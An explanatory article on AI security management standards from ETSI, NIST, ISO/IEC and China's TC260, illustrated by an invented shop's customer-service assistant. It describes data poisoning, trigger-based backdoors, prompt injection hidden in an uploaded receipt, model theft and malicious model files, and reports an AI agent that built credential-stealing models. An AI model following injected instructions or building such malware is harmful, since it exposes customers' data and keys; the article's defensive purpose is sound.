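# Security Standards for AI Systems: Risk Management, Supply Chains and Operations

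## What do AI security management standards cover, and who writes them?

AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its users against deliberate attack. It is part of cybersecurity and involves much of the same daily work, such as deciding who may log in to a machine, repairing known flaws and keeping records of what happened. AI adds further problems because much of a system's behaviour comes from its training data and can't be determined by reading the program code. Standards bodies and governments have responded with documents on how to organise, carry out and review security work for AI. These security management standards mainly cover three practices: managing an organisation's security risks, securing the models, software and datasets it gets from outside, and keeping the system secure once people are using it, including any services the organisation buys for that purpose.

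### A shop and its assistant

Consider an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances and wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The assistant uses a language model, a very large file of numbers (the weights) that turns a customer's message into a reply. The shop downloads a model that an AI laboratory has released free on a public website. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on a dataset of old customer-service conversations bought from a data company. Open-source software runs the model and connects it to the shop's order database, so that the assistant can look up an order and issue a small refund. The shop runs all of this on computers rented from a cloud service. The shop itself contributes the fine-tuning, some connecting code and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before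 each conversation. Everything that comes from outside the shop makes up the assistant's AI supply chain.

Attackers can get in at several points. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change how the model behaves. For instance, someone could slip conversations into the purchased dataset in which every customer who complains twice gets a refund. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. An assistant with a backdoor might pass all the shop's tests and then approve any refund when a message includes one odd phrase. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as white text on a white background in an uploaded receipt, and the model follows them against the shop's wishes. This requires no access to the training. Model theft means copying the model, either by taking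 the weights from the server or by asking it enough questions to train an imitation on the answers. The shop's model began as a free download, so a thief would mostly want what the fine-tuning added, which may include traces of real customers' conversations.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, divides security duties mainly among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data the system needs. One organisation can hold several roles. The shop is a developer because it fine-tuned the model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian for its order records. The laboratory that made the original model is also a developer, and the data company is presumably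 the custodian of the conversations it sells. The standard also names end-users (here the customers and the shop's staff) and "affected entities", but gives them few duties.

The website that hosted the download is harder to classify. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on which ETSI's standard is based, includes a table of typical cases. Companies that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope", and the government refers them to its general codes on software and company governance. If the shop downloads a tampered model, the website may therefore have no AI-specific duty under the UK code, leaving the shop to check the model itself.

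### Requirements, recommendations and law

A standard is a text that a recognised body has agreed through a fixed procedure, so that many organisations can work to the same rules. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI does not allow the word "must" in its documents, except in direct citation.

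One provision in ETSI's standard uses both verbs. A developer or system operator that works with an external provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment, and should ensure that the provider is following the standard. The shop must therefore assess its cloud company, but it can keep using one that follows no AI security standard and still meet the requirement.

A "shall" also binds only those who have agreed to it or are obliged by someone else to follow it. The UK government defines the word in its code as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", and it is normal for a voluntary code to contain requirements. The shop can ignore the whole code without breaking any law, but it can't truthfully advertise that it complies if it ignores one of the requirements.

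Documents that look alike can differ a good deal in force. Guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894, an international document on managing AI risks, offers advice, and auditors cannot certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, contain requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. Laws are binding, and legislators sometimes rely on standards to fill in the detail. In China, national standards can be either mandatory or recommended, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. It places technical documents, which may later become national standards, and implementation guidelines below both.

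### Where the three practices come from

TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. In 2019 most Chinese standards on AI security dealt with single applications such as fingerprint readers and vehicles, and few dealt with AI as such. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) proposed filling the gap with a system of standards in six parts: foundations; data, algorithms and models; technology and systems; management and services; testing and evaluation; and products and applications. The products it suggested standardising first included smart door locks, smart speakers and "smart customer service", which would cover the shop's assistant.

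The three practices derive from the "management and services" part, though that part has four members. TC260 justified the group by saying that AI depends on data, models and infrastructure, has complex components and a complex supply chain, and needs a high level of security in operation.

TC260 planned risk management standards with requirements and practical guidelines for technology, staff and management, to address the risks from every other part of the system. For supply chains, it planned to adapt existing information and communications technology standards to secure the supply of what AI is made from. It also wanted purchasing requirements for buyers in telecommunications, energy, transport, power and finance. Operations standards would cover personnel, day-to-day running and emergency response once a service had launched, to keep the business going.

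The remaining standard, on service capability, covers the technical and managerial abilities a company needs before it provides AI services to others. If the shop hired an agency to run its assistant, it could hold the agency to this standard. Service capability fits the group a little awkwardly, because TC260 names only risk management, supply chains and operations in its opening sentence on the group, and adds service capability later, in the diagram and at the end of the list. It is the only one of the four, though, on TC260's list of standards to write first.

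The word 安全 (*anquan*) is difficult to translate in all the Chinese documents because it means both security (protection against deliberate harm) and safety (protection against accidents). TC260 called AI security a part of cybersecurity, as ETSI does, but its definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and fairness and transparency as well as confidentiality. A Chinese standard on "secure operation" may thus cover a server failure that no attacker caused.

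The group kept its name but lost most of its internal division in MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which China's industry ministry issued that June with the internet regulator and two other bodies. The guide has seven parts for AI standards of every kind. The last, "safety and governance", lists "safety and security management and services" as a single entry with no further breakdown. Service capability has moved to the standards on testing and on large models, where the ministry planned assessments of how mature a provider's services are. The guide also mentions "supply chain management" and "risk management", but under manufacturing, where they refer to using AI to run a factory.

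TC260's own plans kept more of the old structure. By December 2024 the committee had a draft AI Security Governance Standards System with 43 current and planned projects in five groups, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). One group, security management, covered development, operations and supply chains, among other things. Risk management seems to have moved up a level, to the AI Security Governance Framework that TC260 had released that September. The whole system follows from this framework, which is essentially a list of risks with a countermeasure for each.

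The public consultation on version 1.0 of the system ran from 26 January to 21 February 2025. By SESEC's count, TC260 had by then published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three implementation guidelines, and was working on eight more items, one of them mandatory. The groups had changed slightly since the December version. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists testing and evaluation in place of "foundational support", but security management remained a group.

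Version 1.0 has probably never become final. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* (2025) ends with the close of the consultation. Just over a year later, at a meeting from 31 March to 3 April 2026, TC260 set up a new working group on AI security, WG9. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists proposing a standardisation framework as one of the group's tasks. That task would be odd if the committee had already settled the framework, although committees sometimes reopen what they have adopted.

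Work on individual standards is going ahead without the plan. SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a finished national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. WG9 discussed eight new proposals and five standards in progress at its first meeting. By its second, in May 2026, it was considering 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Two of the projects are to be mandatory. One of these sets basic security requirements for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. SESEC notes objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could come too early. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, so it might well count as an agent under such a standard. Its owner would then have to comply, whereas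 following a recommended standard would be optional.

The people who write these documents come largely from the companies that will have to apply them. Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese arm of IBM were among the institutions that wrote TC260's white paper. WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. ETSI (2026) describes itself as an independent non-profit body with more than 900 members from over 60 countries, including large and small companies, universities and governments. Firms know best what is practical in their own systems, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet.

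### How a British code became a European standard

EN 304 223 began in Britain. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly published guidelines for secure AI system development. According to the UK government, 19 international partners endorsed them. The government then drafted a code of practice that builds on the guidelines and sought comments on it between May and August 2024. About 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what the average organisation thinks. The government published the code on 31 January 2025, having already said that it intended the text to become an ETSI standard.

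The British code quickly became a European standard. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted the revised text as a full European Standard on 8 December 2025, a little over ten months after the British code came out. The change in status required national standards bodies to publish or endorse the text as a national standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

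ETSI changed little. Both texts have the same 13 principles in the same five phases, from secure design through development, deployment and maintenance to the end of a system's life, and many provisions are identical word for word. ETSI widened the definition of a system operator to include whoever is responsible for a system's "ongoing maintenance", and added notes relating its roles to those in the EU's AI Act. For the shop, the wider definition means that a contractor who only keeps the assistant running now clearly falls under the standard.

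Three of TC260's four topics also appear in ETSI's principles. Principle 3 covers evaluating threats and managing risks, principle 7 covers the supply chain, and principles 11 and 12 cover updates and monitoring. The fourth topic, service capability, has no principle of its own. TC260 had in mind a standard for the provider to meet, whereas ETSI requires buyers to investigate outside providers and recommends that they get assurance from them.

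### The American documents and a change of name

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes these standards. It is a federal agency, but many private companies also use its security publications. NIST has two relevant projects. Its Cyber AI Profile selects outcomes from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and ranks them for AI. Its control overlays adapt SP 800-53, a large general catalogue of security measures, to particular kinds of AI system.

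NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems have been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) since 20 October 2026. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Under the order, "SI" covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, so NIST would call even the shop's modest assistant an "SI system". Researchers, by contrast, ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one. Agencies need not change older documents, and some still write "AI" in new ones, as Giella (2026) reported in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

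### The main documents in December 2026

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, to support the AI Act. The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The dates in the last column are for the stage shown, and drafts may have advanced since then.

| Document | Issuer | Type | Status and date |
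|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Certifiable requirements for information security; not specific to AI | Published; current edition 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Certifiable requirements for managing AI | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | Guidance on AI risk management | Published February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Draft for ballot, 2025 |
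| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Voluntary baseline requirements for AI security | Adopted 8 December 2025; deadline for national adoption 30 September 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Preliminary draft, December 2025; workshop January 2026 |
| Control overlays for SI (formerly AI) systems | NIST | Adaptations of a general catalogue of controls | Concept paper, August 2025; one annotated outline, January 2026; no full draft on the project page |
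| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Requirements in support of the EU AI Act | Draft |
| AI Security Standards System V1.0 | TC260 | Plan for a family of standards | Consultation closed 21 February 2025; no adoption in Digital Policy Alert's timeline |

The shop could start work on EN 304 223 today. It would get less from NIST's overlays, because the only outline so far is for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies and does not hold conversations. Assistants are one of the five uses NIST proposes to cover.

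## How does an organisation work through the security risks of an AI system?

An organisation can't remove every security risk from an AI system, so it has to decide which risks to spend money on reducing and which to accept. The procedure is older than modern AI. The organisation sets the scope, lists what it wants to protect and identifies the threats. It then estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, chooses controls (measures that lower a risk), accepts the remaining risk, and later reviews the result. ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on information security risk, describes roughly this sequence for organisations of every kind.

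The AI documents follow the same sequence of steps as general risk management but change what each step covers. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general risk guidelines to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires any organisation seeking certification to carry out the main steps. In the United States, NIST describes its general Risk Management Framework as suitable for any type of information system "without modification".

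### Scope and assets

The shop with the customer-service assistant first has to decide what counts as the system. The scope should include the order database, the refund function and the documents that customers upload, as well as the language model, because the larger dangers come from what the shop has connected to the model. The model can't issue a refund or open an order record by itself. ETSI requires developers and operators to start this work while they are still deciding whether to build the system, and to write down the business need alongside the security risks. If the shop finds that it only needs a better page about deliveries, it could decide not to build the assistant.

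Under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation also determines its role, for example as a producer or a user of AI. ISO/IEC 23894 helps at this stage because it covers aims other than security, such as fairness and safety, and sources of risk such as heavy automation or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. The shop should decide deliberately whether to include fairness, and it may well leave it to a separate assessment.

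Management also has to decide how much risk to accept. Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its goals, and risk tolerance is the limit it sets for a particular kind of risk. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to include AI risks in their formal statements of risk appetite and risk tolerance, and to revisit these statements often because attacks and defences keep changing.

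The organisation next lists its assets. ETSI requires this inventory to include the connections between them. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues recommend listing models, data, agents, access keys and the interfaces through which programs call a model, along with the permissions of each. The same list would suit the shop's assistant. It can be hard to compile because suppliers increasingly build AI into software that an organisation already owns, and may not make this obvious.

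The shop must also judge how sensitive each asset is. According to Megas and colleagues, a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach in use. The shop's fine-tuned model therefore needs the same protection as the conversations in its training data, and an assistant that can search the whole order database is as sensitive as the database.

### Finding the threats

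ISO/IEC 27005 describes two ways to look for threats. An organisation can start from events, asking who might attack, what they want and how they could get it, or it can go through its assets and ask what could go wrong with each. The shop would probably do some of both. It would identify the dishonest customer who wants refunds by starting from events, and the purchased dataset, which someone may have poisoned, by going through its assets.

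Three catalogues help with the risks specific to AI. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on the consequences of AI-specific threats throughout a system's life and on how to detect and reduce those threats. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal, such as causing a breakdown, producing wrong outputs or extracting private information. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, arranges attackers' techniques by the stage of the attack, from first scouting to final damage, and includes cases from real systems.

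The uploaded receipt with instructions in white text is an example of what AI 100-2 classes as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to type anything to the model. A shop that checks only typed messages will miss it. The security team can use ATLAS to trace the later steps, in which the model follows the instructions, searches the order database and puts another customer's address in its reply. The team can look for a control at each step, and a later control may still help if an earlier one fails.

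Any catalogue of known attacks is incomplete. Megas and colleagues recommend following AI research as well as the usual security bulletins, because new prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) are more likely to appear in the research. They also warn that an AI system may behave unexpectedly when its input is unlike anything in its training data. An attacker can exploit such behaviour before the technique has been catalogued.

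### Likelihood, harm and NIST's priorities

The shop now estimates the likelihood and harm of each threat, using either words or numbers, as ISO/IEC 27005 allows. Managers can quickly agree on words such as "unlikely" and "serious" without meaning the same thing by them. One may take "unlikely" to mean once in three years and another once in thirty. Words also don't let the shop compare a control's benefit with its price.

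ISO/IEC 42001 adds a separate assessment of how the system could affect individuals and society. This matters for security because a data leak harms the customers whose details it exposes, and much of that harm may never appear in the shop's accounts.

The results go into a risk register, a list that typically shows each risk with its likelihood, its harm, the planned response and the person responsible. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft that covers all kinds of technology, explains how an enterprise can combine the registers of its separate parts to show its leaders the overall risk. Megas and colleagues want organisations to add AI to their existing risk management. With a separate AI register, an organisation could easily miss that the assistant and the shop's website depend on the same database.

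A register may contain dozens of risks, and few organisations can deal with them all at once. NIST's Cyber AI Profile was meant to help them choose where to start. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes, called subcategories, that a security programme should achieve. Megas and colleagues rank each subcategory separately for three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, for instance to sort through security alerts, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The ranks are 1 (high priority), 2 (moderate) and 3 ("foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low).

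Subcategory PR.AA-05, for example, begins "Access permissions, entitlements, and authorizations are defined in a policy, managed, enforced, and reviewed" and then adds two principles. Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its job requires, and separation of duties means that no single person or program controls every step of a sensitive task.

The ranks are 1 for Secure, 2 for Defend and 1 for Thwart. Secure ranks high because AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, and so may need their own rules on permissions. The shop's assistant, for example, shouldn't simply inherit the access of the employee who installed it. Under Defend, an AI tool that watched the shop's logs would need regular reviews of its privileges, like any other powerful account. Thwart has no advice specific to AI, but it ranks high because attackers can use AI to try passwords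 and keys on a large scale.

Many readers of the draft found the ranks unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which draws on more than 1,400 comments, offers four options. NIST could define the three levels better, add a fourth level for things to do first, replace the ranks with a measure of how much AI changes each outcome, or drop the ranks, which it prefers. It argues that priorities differ between a hospital and a retailer, that ranks could conflict with those in other profiles, and that they would soon be out of date. It also worries that a security manager could lose an argument over budget because NIST had given an essential security measure a rank of 3.

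The draft supports that last worry. Under Secure, assessing critical suppliers before a purchase has a rank of 3, so an organisation that strictly followed the ranks could buy its dataset first and vet the seller later. The ranks also seem to mix urgency with novelty. In the part of the framework called Identify, all six outcomes with a rank of 1 under Secure come with advice specific to AI, while seven of the eight with a rank of 3 have none. NIST's third option would at least have labelled this difference accurately. Without any ranks, though, small organisations will face 106 outcomes with little help on where to start, and they are the least able to work it out for themselves.

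### Choosing and adapting controls

ISO/IEC 27005 sets out four broad ways to respond to a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, reduce it with controls, share it through insurance or a contract, or keep it. The shop could avoid fraudulent refunds by taking the refund function away from the assistant and sending those requests to staff. Security teams sometimes go straight to controls and forget that they can avoid the risk.

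ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to check the controls it has selected against those in the standard's annex. The organisation then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. The statement contains little technical detail on how to apply a control to a model.

NIST's control overlays are meant to supply that detail. NIST starts with a particular use of AI, makes a notional risk assessment, compares the risks with the controls that organisations already have, and adapts controls from SP 800-53 to cover what is missing. NIST (2026) illustrates the result in an annotated outline for predictive AI, using the examples of a system that forecasts machine failures and one that screens job applicants.

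NIST changes more of control RA-05, vulnerability scanning, than of any other control in the outline, which makes it a good example. The original wording is in FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

| Part of RA-05 | Before tailoring | After tailoring for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency, or at random under a process, that the organisation defines | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation bases on its risk assessment |
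| What to consider | The system and the applications it hosts | Also machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, shifting computing resources and model files |

The original control leaves the timing blank. NIST has partly filled it in, but the organisation still chooses the regular interval and decides which changes are "significant". It must also still scan when someone reports a relevant new vulnerability. No tailoring removes the limits of scanning, since a scanner looks for known flaws in software and settings. It could find an outdated library on the shop's server, but it would not normally detect that the model follows instructions in a receipt.

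The overlay for least privilege, AC-06, is more useful against prompt injection. NIST extends the control from people to services, AI agents, models and the pipelines that train them. It suggests giving each of these its own identity and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers. ETSI similarly requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each.

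An organisation using the overlays should already have a risk management process. NIST also assumes it has applied the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems, whose failure would do serious harm. A federal agency will usually have done this, but the shop probably hasn't and would need to start with ordinary access control and backups.

It would also have to wait for the right volume. NIST planned to publish drafts of the general method and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, followed by volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents. Its project page still lists neither draft. NIST also planned to release an initial public draft of the Cyber AI Profile during 2026, but the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no such draft.

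NIST did issue two related drafts in the meantime. Witte's was published on 22 October. The other, from 19 August, is a guide to using AI to measure an organisation's progress against the Cybersecurity Framework. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, it contains sample prompts, such as one for finding gaps in a security policy, and advises that qualified staff always review the answers before the organisation relies on them. It covers AI as an assessment tool, so it doesn't replace the missing drafts on securing AI.

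### What a control is worth

ETSI requires system operators to consider the cost of controls, in line with their tolerance for risk. The simplest way to do so is to calculate an expected loss, the number of incidents expected in a year multiplied by the cost of each.

Suppose the shop's assistant can read every customer's record, and the shop expects prompt injection to cause a leak once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. Each leak would cost $500,000 in investigation, notices to customers, legal claims and lost business. The expected loss is 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000 a year.

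The shop is considering two controls. The first costs $20,000 a year and limits the assistant to the record of the customer it is talking to. An injected instruction can then expose only that record, so each leak costs $50,000. The second is a filter that checks messages and documents for hidden instructions. It costs $30,000 a year and halves the number of leaks.

| Controls in place | Yearly cost of controls | Total yearly cost at 0.2 leaks | Total yearly cost at 2 leaks |
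|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter only | $30,000 | $80,000 | $530,000 |
| Access limit only | $20,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $55,000 | $100,000 |

The totals include the cost of both the controls and the leaks that still happen. At 0.2 leaks a year, either control is better than nothing. The filter alone saves $50,000 for $30,000, and the access limit alone saves $90,000 for $20,000. These savings can't be added together, because their sum of $140,000 is more than the shop's expected loss without controls. Once access is limited, the remaining expected loss is only $10,000 a year. Adding the filter would halve that, saving $5,000 for $30,000, so the shop should buy only the access limit.

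At 2 leaks a year, the answer changes to buying both the access limit and the filter. The access limit cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $100,000. The filter then halves the remaining loss, saving $50,000 at a cost of $30,000.

### When the attack rate is a guess

Nobody knows the attack rate. Attack techniques change within months, victims have reasons to keep quiet, and a figure from one assistant may not apply to another with different tools and data. The shop's own history is too short to help much. If leaks happen independently and the shop notices all of them, a rate of 0.2 a year gives a 67% chance of two years without a leak, and a rate of 0.02 gives a 96% chance. Two years without a leak are therefore very weak evidence about which rate is right, although the expected losses differ by a factor of ten.

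The shop often needs to know only whether the leak rate is high enough for a control to pay for itself. The access limit costs $20,000 a year and saves $450,000 on every leak, so it is worth buying if the shop expects more than about 0.044 leaks a year, or one every 22 years. Two people who estimate the rate at 0.1 and 10 leaks a year can therefore agree to buy it.

Once access is limited, the filter saves $25,000 for each leak the shop would otherwise have had, so it breaks even at 1.2 leaks a year. Two years without a leak are more informative here, because at that rate the shop would have only a 9% chance of seeing none.

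The reply works less well for the other numbers in the calculation. A filter that halves the number of leaks in a test may do much worse against an attacker who rewrites the hidden text until it gets through. If the filter stops only a tenth of leaks, the shop would need to expect more than six a year before the filter paid for itself. The $30,000 may also be too low if it leaves out the cost of blocking customers' honest messages. Megas and colleagues say that when false alarms are the more serious problem, an organisation should choose a measure that shows them clearly, because a single score that combines them with missed attacks can obscure them.

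Attackers may also react to the access limit. If they can no longer steal the whole database at once, they might collect records one at a time, causing more leaks at $50,000 each. The limit would pay for itself until leaks rose eightfold, from 0.2 to 1.6 a year, but the filter would be worth adding once they passed 1.2 a year. After introducing a control, the shop should recalculate using the leak rate it expects once attackers have adapted.

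An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. With no controls and a rate of 0.2, the shop has about an 18% chance of at least one leak in any year, and a single $500,000 loss might put it out of business. The owner could sensibly pay more than $100,000 a year to avoid that risk, which is why people usually buy insurance. The risk of such a large loss is a further reason to prefer the access limit, because it makes each leak smaller, while the filter only makes a large leak rarer.

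The $100,000 figure is still unreliable, but the shop can use the calculations to rank its options and see which guesses matter. It would learn less from rating prompt injection as "likely" and "serious".

### ETSI's Principle 3

ETSI's third principle requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. Threat modelling, the methodical search for ways to attack a system, should include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Model inversion means working out sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers, and membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in that data. The examples don't include prompt injection, although the standard's introduction mentions it, so a shop that treated them as a complete list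 would miss its most obvious threat.

ETSI requires threat modelling and risk management to address the risks that arise whenever someone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. It sets no minimum size for the change, whereas NIST's tailored scanning control applies after "significant" changes. Taken literally, ETSI's provision could require the shop to review the threats again whenever it adjusts how varied the model's answers may be.

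There is a technical reason to reassess an AI system's risks even after small changes, though doing so sounds excessive. NIST notes in its overlay outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and Megas and colleagues think some effects of small changes to AI systems cannot be known in advance. A sensible organisation would probably use a short checklist for small changes and repeat the full assessment only for new tools, new data or a new model, but it is less clear whether an assessor would accept the checklist.

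Principle 3 also covers functions that a system doesn't need. A model may accept images and sound when the application uses only text, which gives attackers extra ways in. ETSI requires developers to "manage" the resulting risks but doesn't explicitly require them to remove the functions. This weaker requirement is probably realistic, because the shop can't easily remove sound processing from a finished model, though it can block audio files before they reach it. Where removal is easy, as with a connection to a database that the assistant never uses, it is plainly the better way to manage the risk.

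If developers identify a threat that they can't resolve, they shall tell the system operators, who shall tell the end-users. The message should include a detailed description of the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. As the shop is both developer and operator, it would have to inform its customers and staff of any such threat it found in its own assistant. The laboratory that made the original model may tell the shop less, because ETSI notes that some of the developers' provisions are less applicable to systems involving open-source models.

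A detailed account of a weakness that nobody can repair can help attackers as well as users. ETSI doesn't discuss this conflict in the provision, but it requires only that users be told about the threat, and recommends giving them the details. So the shop could warn customers against uploading documents from strangers without explaining exactly which wording gets past its filter.

### Accepting the remaining risk and reviewing it

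At the end of Principle 3, ETSI asks readers to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they have applied controls. It doesn't say what the risk is higher than, but presumably means the risk in conventional software. ETSI cites no figures or measurements, so the statement is best read as expert judgement. Because of this remaining risk, an organisation that keeps its usual risk tolerance for AI may find some uses too risky, whatever controls it applies.

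Somebody therefore has to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk. If the shop buys only the access limit, the residual risk is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, from leaks that cost $50,000 each. The approval matters because the people who build an assistant usually want to launch it, while a named manager who has to sign for a possible $50,000 loss has a reason to ask how they arrived at that figure.

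A decision to accept a risk is valid only while the facts behind it hold. An organisation following ISO/IEC 42001 has to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Megas and colleagues recommend version control for every change to hardware, software, configuration values and training data, so that a team can connect a new fault with a recent change. Because the effects of a change are hard to predict, a review of a modified AI system needs new tests as well as a meeting, and it depends on monitoring to show how the system has behaved in use.

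### Is AI security ordinary security plus a few controls?

Much of the process so far resembles securing conventional software, such as a payroll system. The controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any type of software, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for a public discussion in April. NIST gives the example of encryption, which protects a file of model weights in the same way as any other stored data. Participants in the Profile's development have also consistently asked the agency to build on existing practice.

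The overlay outline supports the claim in more detail. NIST works through 11 controls for predictive AI, all from the existing catalogue, and changes none of their requirements. It fills in a blank in the scanning control and otherwise only adds explanation. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline that the outline assumes. "A few" is still an understatement, because NIST lists 48 more candidate controls, although many of those are also routine for federal systems.

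The draft Profile is more evenly split. Where Megas and colleagues had nothing specific to say about AI, they wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In the Identify part of the framework, this phrase appears under Secure for 10 of the 21 outcomes. The other 11 have advice specific to AI, including those on identifying vulnerabilities, recording threats and keeping track of data. The count covers only one part of an early draft, and Megas and colleagues call their judgements subjective, but the count suggests that AI makes more difference to understanding the risks than to the list of controls.

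Some commenters told NIST that the phrase hides real differences. They pointed to prompt attacks, the theft of model weights and the risks in training data, which they believe standard controls cannot handle. The Profile gives an example of their concern. The owner of a program that fetches customer records with a fixed database query can control exactly what comes back, but has much less control over what an AI system retrieves and shares when it searches by meaning. A rule such as "show only the delivery date" is easy to enforce with a fixed query, but an AI model may include a neighbour's address because it seemed relevant.

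The shop's access limit is an ordinary control that avoids this problem. The database blocks access to other customers' records whatever request the model sends, so the limit works even if the shop can't recognise a prompt injection. In the worked example, it saves far more than the filter, which is the measure designed for AI. The claim is right to that extent, and an organisation with little money should usually fix its permissions before it buys specialised AI security products.

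Ordinary security relies on finding a flaw, repairing it and checking that the repair worked. Megas and colleagues describe the vulnerabilities of AI systems as harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and some are inherent in the model or its training data. A software company can often correct a faulty line of code within a day, but a shop whose model follows instructions written on a receipt has no equivalent line to correct. If the shop retrains the model, it has to test everything else again.

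NIST now wants to replace the disputed phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is more accurate because it describes the result of a search and allows for later findings. But under NIST's preferred definition, the new phrase would still mean, wherever it appears, that organisations' existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. A search that has found nothing so far is weak support for that claim.

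## How do compromised models and software get into an AI system, and what must buyers check?

An attacker who tampers with the shop's model, training data or software before the shop installs them doesn't need to break in. The access limit in the worked example wouldn't stop every such attack, because malicious code on the shop's server could steal the database password and bypass the model.

### The main routes

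Some model files run code when someone opens them. Programmers often save models with pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that loads the file carries out those instructions. Other models come with separate program files, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, that stole passwords and keys in this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built the models, and the first one stole the agent's keys 14 seconds after the agent uploaded it. JFrog found no real victims.

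A model can also be harmful when its file contains no program code, only ordinary numbers and settings. An attacker can put a backdoor in the weights by training the model on examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour.

To get either kind of model to a victim, attackers open accounts with names close to those of well-known companies, or take over a genuine account, and rely on people trusting the name. They can do much the same with software. An assistant like the shop's may depend on hundreds of packages, many of which the shop has never heard of because other packages install them. Someone who steals one maintainer's publishing key can reach everyone who installs the next version of that maintainer's package.

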